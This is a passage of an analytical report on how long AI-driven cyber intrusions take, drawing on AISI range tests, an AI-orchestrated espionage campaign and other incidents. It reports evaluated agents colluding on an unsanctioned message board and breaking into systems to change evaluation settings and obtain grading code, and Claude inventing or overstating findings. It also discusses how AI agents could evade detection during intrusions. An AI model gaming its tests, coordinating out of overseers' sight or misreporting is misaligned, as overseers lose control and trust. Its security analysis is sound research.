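The AI Security Institute (AISI) raised its estimate of how long a human expert would need to finish the range from 14 hours in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* to 20 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. The later post doesn't explain the increase. AISI calls both figures estimates, so neither should be read as a person's recorded time. Even for its shorter hacking tasks, AISI timed experts on only a little over a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It warns that those estimates could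 be too high or too low.

This uncertainty is small compared with the error from counting waiting as work. Going from 14 to 20 hours is about half a doubling, which would move a forecast by roughly two months. Using elapsed hours for the attack on Ireland's health service would move it by about 15 months.

The steps also vary in length. In AISI's earlier paper, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that an expert would need about six hours for those, out of 14 for all 32. That averages about 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. An agent that completes two-thirds of the steps may therefore have done less than half the work.

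Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. Some of them may have failed only because they ran out of tokens. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run, and the model's results were still improving as it approached that limit.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the difference between versions could easily be chance. A model that succeeded 45% of the time would finish three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The results on Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial equipment, are better evidence of improvement. The newer version finished that range in 3 of 10 runs, while the earlier version got stuck in its ordinary office systems.

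The Last Ones takes about as many working hours as some real intrusions. An expert would need 20 hours to complete it, which is more than the nine hours that the faster of The DFIR Report's two Akira attacks could have taken, and close to the low estimate of 19 for the Irish attack. But the range had no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI didn't penalise agents for actions that would set off alerts. An expert who had to stay hidden would probably need more than 20 hours.

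*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) described a joint British and American assessment from July 2026 and concluded that autonomous intrusion into a weakly defended company network was no longer limited to a few closed models.

### Zero Energy

In its earlier ranges, the AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left a weak route for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its next range, which had stronger security and no planted route, so an agent had to find its own way through. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

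| Range | Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

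GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The median cost was between $10 and $11 per hour for both models, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

GPT-6 Astra's typical run is good evidence that an agent can pursue one intrusion for nearly two days without human help. But the more capable model needed only about a third of that time. A longer run requires the agent to stay on track for longer, but it can also mean that the agent is slower at finding the way in. The length of an AI's attack is therefore no better a measure of how hard the job was than the calendar length of a human's attack.

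These running times can't be converted directly into expert hours, because agents usually work faster than people. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives no expert estimate for Zero Energy, and AISI itself couldn't say precisely how much harder the range was than The Last Ones. If GPT-6.2 Astra worked at an expert's pace, its median run would represent about 15 hours of labour. At four times that pace, it would represent 62 hours, which is close to the estimate of 73 for the Irish attack. (AISI spent five months creating the range, but that was the time needed to build a secure network, not to break into one.)

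The test conditions made the attack easier. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and although the network had automated defences, no security team was watching it. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that they effectively started with a foothold in the network. AISI plans to run separate tests for attacks from outside the network and attacks from an existing foothold.

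The unintended access matters less for studying duration than for studying break-ins generally, because many human operators also start with access somebody else obtained, and the long, uncertain part of their work comes afterwards. The lack of real users matters more. An agent in a network without users never has to decide whether to wait for an administrator to log in, as BRICKSTORM's operators did.

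Agents also differ from human crews in how many intrusions they can work on at once. Constantin dates the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, a period of at most 96 hours. Given the median and fastest times, the 12 runs must have taken at least 124 hours in total, so some of them overlapped. A ransomware operator with 12 victims has to leave most of them waiting, while somebody with enough computing power can run 12 agents at the same time.

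AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking ability. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of that rating by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a general goal. The definition sets no minimum duration for the attack, while IAPS's threshold for dangerous agents refers to operations that take teams of hackers several months. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold with an attack that takes an afternoon, which would not show whether it could carry out the operations IAPS describes.

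### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People typically stepped in at four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking into it.

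Anthropic's examples give times for two phases. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours looking for a weakness and working out how to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours collecting and sorting data, and a person spent five to 20 minutes deciding what to take. Across both phases, the AI worked for three to ten hours and people worked for seven to 30 minutes.

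If each of the six decisions took 20 minutes, a person would spend two hours on one victim. This estimate leaves out the work of building the attack system and choosing targets, but the group could spread much of that work across 30 organisations.

In a campaign like this, active operator time could mean only the time a person spent reviewing results, which was about two hours, or it could also include Claude's work, which would make it several times longer. The combined time is better for comparing the attack with a human team's, while the person's time alone is better for estimating how many victims one person could handle. An investigator with only the victim's logs probably couldn't separate the person's time from Claude's.

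During the campaign, Claude kept structured notes on the accounts it had found, the services it had explored and the progress of each attack. Anthropic reports that operations continued across sessions over several days without people having to reconstruct what had happened. The group also appears to have handed lasting access to other teams once Claude had collected what the group wanted.

That hand-off makes the campaign much weaker evidence about the months that follow a break-in. Anthropic could see what its own model did, but other teams may have maintained the access by hand or with different software. The AI seems to have handled the busy period at the start, much like the first five days of the Lunar Spider intrusion.

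Claude's notes weren't fully reliable either, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. People who reviewed the results every few hours could catch some of these errors before the next phase. Otherwise, a false success could go into the notes and mislead every later session. People did 10 to 20% of the work, but they may have contributed more to the campaign's coherence than that share suggests.

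### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested by OpenAI for their hacking skills, not working for a spy agency or a criminal group. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI scored the test, not to steal the answers.

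With so many agents, the total amount of work is a poor guide to how long the attack took. Suppose each of the 700 spent half an hour on it, for a total of 350 hours. The active time would be half an hour if they all worked at once, but more than two weeks if they worked one after another without a break, which could make the attack look like a patient campaign.

Agents could post what they had learned on the message board and others could start from there, so the attack could outlast any individual run. OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, gives a smaller example from 19 July. Five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code.

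The agents seem to have passed on unfinished work while the attack was still under way. The leaked ransomware records show hardly any hand-offs of this kind.

The break-in is still an easier test of hand-offs than a months-long intrusion would be. An agent that read a message soon after another agent posted it could check the finding while the network was much the same, which isn't possible after a gap of several weeks. With hundreds of agents, individual failures also matter less. If 50 of them misunderstood a message and wasted their runs, 650 would remain. A spy with one hidden foothold would risk losing it by failing at that rate, because each failed attempt may alert the victim.

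Newer models might need less of this redundancy. OpenAI says that Astra, which it was still preparing for release, was not involved in the break-in. The attack therefore shows what many earlier agents could do together, while Zero Energy shows what a later model could do in a single run.

### Staying hidden

In a months-long intrusion, an attacker must remain unnoticed while defenders look for it, and there is much less evidence that AI can do this than that it can break in. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that the NCSC considered attacks by the models of March 2026 noisy and fairly easy to detect. Three months later, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that AI agents in simulated networks struggled with long series of steps after getting in and left warning signs when defences were active.

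Both findings predate the Astra models, which are much better at breaking in but may not be much better at hiding. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the model averaged 100% on individual tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks in evading defences, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with its perfect record on Zero Energy. "Hardened" probably means different things in the two tests. Zero Energy followed many good security practices, but it had no human defenders, and the setup error gave the model a head start.

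At its peak, the 2025 spying campaign made thousands of requests, often several a second, far faster than a person could work. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September and spent ten days investigating and banning accounts. Attackers who rent a model from a company therefore have to hide from the company as well as from the victim, and every extra week gives the company more activity to examine. They could avoid that problem by running an openly available model on their own computers.

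Researchers could test quiet access without running a test for months. They could stop an agent halfway through a range, change some passwords, replace a few machines, and have a security team investigate one of its footholds. An hour later, they could restart the agent with its own notes and tell it that six weeks had passed. This would test most of what makes a gap difficult. It wouldn't test whether the agent could leave the network alone for those six weeks, but a timer could enforce that in a real campaign.

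### Whether speed shortens a campaign

An AI attacker could shorten a campaign by working faster or by waiting less. If it works $s$ times as fast as people do, then

$$\text{elapsed time} = \frac{\text{active operator time}}{s} + \text{waiting time}$$

The Irish attack had an estimated 73 active hours and 1,295 other hours. The table applies the formula to these figures, using a tenfold increase in speed as an example.

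| Version of the attack | Active hours | Waiting hours | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 73 | 1,295 | 57 days |
| Ten times faster, same waits | 7 | 1,295 | 54 days |
| Same speed, no waits | 73 | 0 | 3 days |
| Ten times faster, no waits | 7 | 0 | 7 hours |

The campaign involved so little active work that doing it faster barely shortens the campaign, whereas removing the waits shortens it greatly, even if the attacker is no faster than the original one.

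Agents could probably remove most of the waits in this case. Nothing in the known timeline suggests that the attackers needed the health service to do anything after the employee opened the spreadsheet. If the gap came from passing access to a second group, or from operators being busy elsewhere, an always-available agent could have started at once. Agents would save less time in a typical ransomware attack, which human operators already finish in about a day.

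Other waits depend on the victim or on outside events, so working faster doesn't remove them. The SolarWinds attackers had to wait about five weeks for customers to start receiving the altered software. A faster attacker would have been ready sooner but would then have waited just as long. Volt Typhoon is preparing for a crisis and can't finish until that crisis happens.

The need for stealth can also cancel out an agent's speed advantage. An agent using an administrator's account would stand out if it opened 1,000 files a minute. To avoid detection, it may have to work at a human pace and during office hours, and its campaign would then last about as long as a person's.

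A shorter campaign is safer for the attacker if the risk of discovery grows with elapsed time, but not if it grows only with hours of activity. Suppose each active hour carries a 1% risk. An attacker who works for 73 hours would then have a 48% chance of remaining undiscovered, whether the work takes three days or two months. If the risk is instead 1% per calendar day, perhaps because defenders regularly search the network, that chance is 56% over 57 days and 97% over three. Real intrusions probably involve both kinds of risk.

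AI could even make some espionage campaigns longer, because it makes keeping access to a network cheaper. A 13-month campaign takes 165 active hours by the central estimate, which would cost around $1,800 at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of about $11 an hour. Running the agent continuously for all 393 days would cost about $103,000, and probably less, since it would read and write little while waiting. Either sum is small for a state, so a spy agency could keep access to organisations that aren't worth an employee's time.

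The SolarWinds attackers had backdoors at nearly 18,000 customers but followed up on only about 100. At the median cost of a Zero Energy run, attempts on all the others would cost roughly $3 million in total, though this estimate is very rough because those networks were very different from a test range. The attackers may have been limited by the risk of exposure rather than by money, since each additional intrusion could have revealed the backdoor that all the others depended on. An attacker with thousands of cheap agents would face the same risk.
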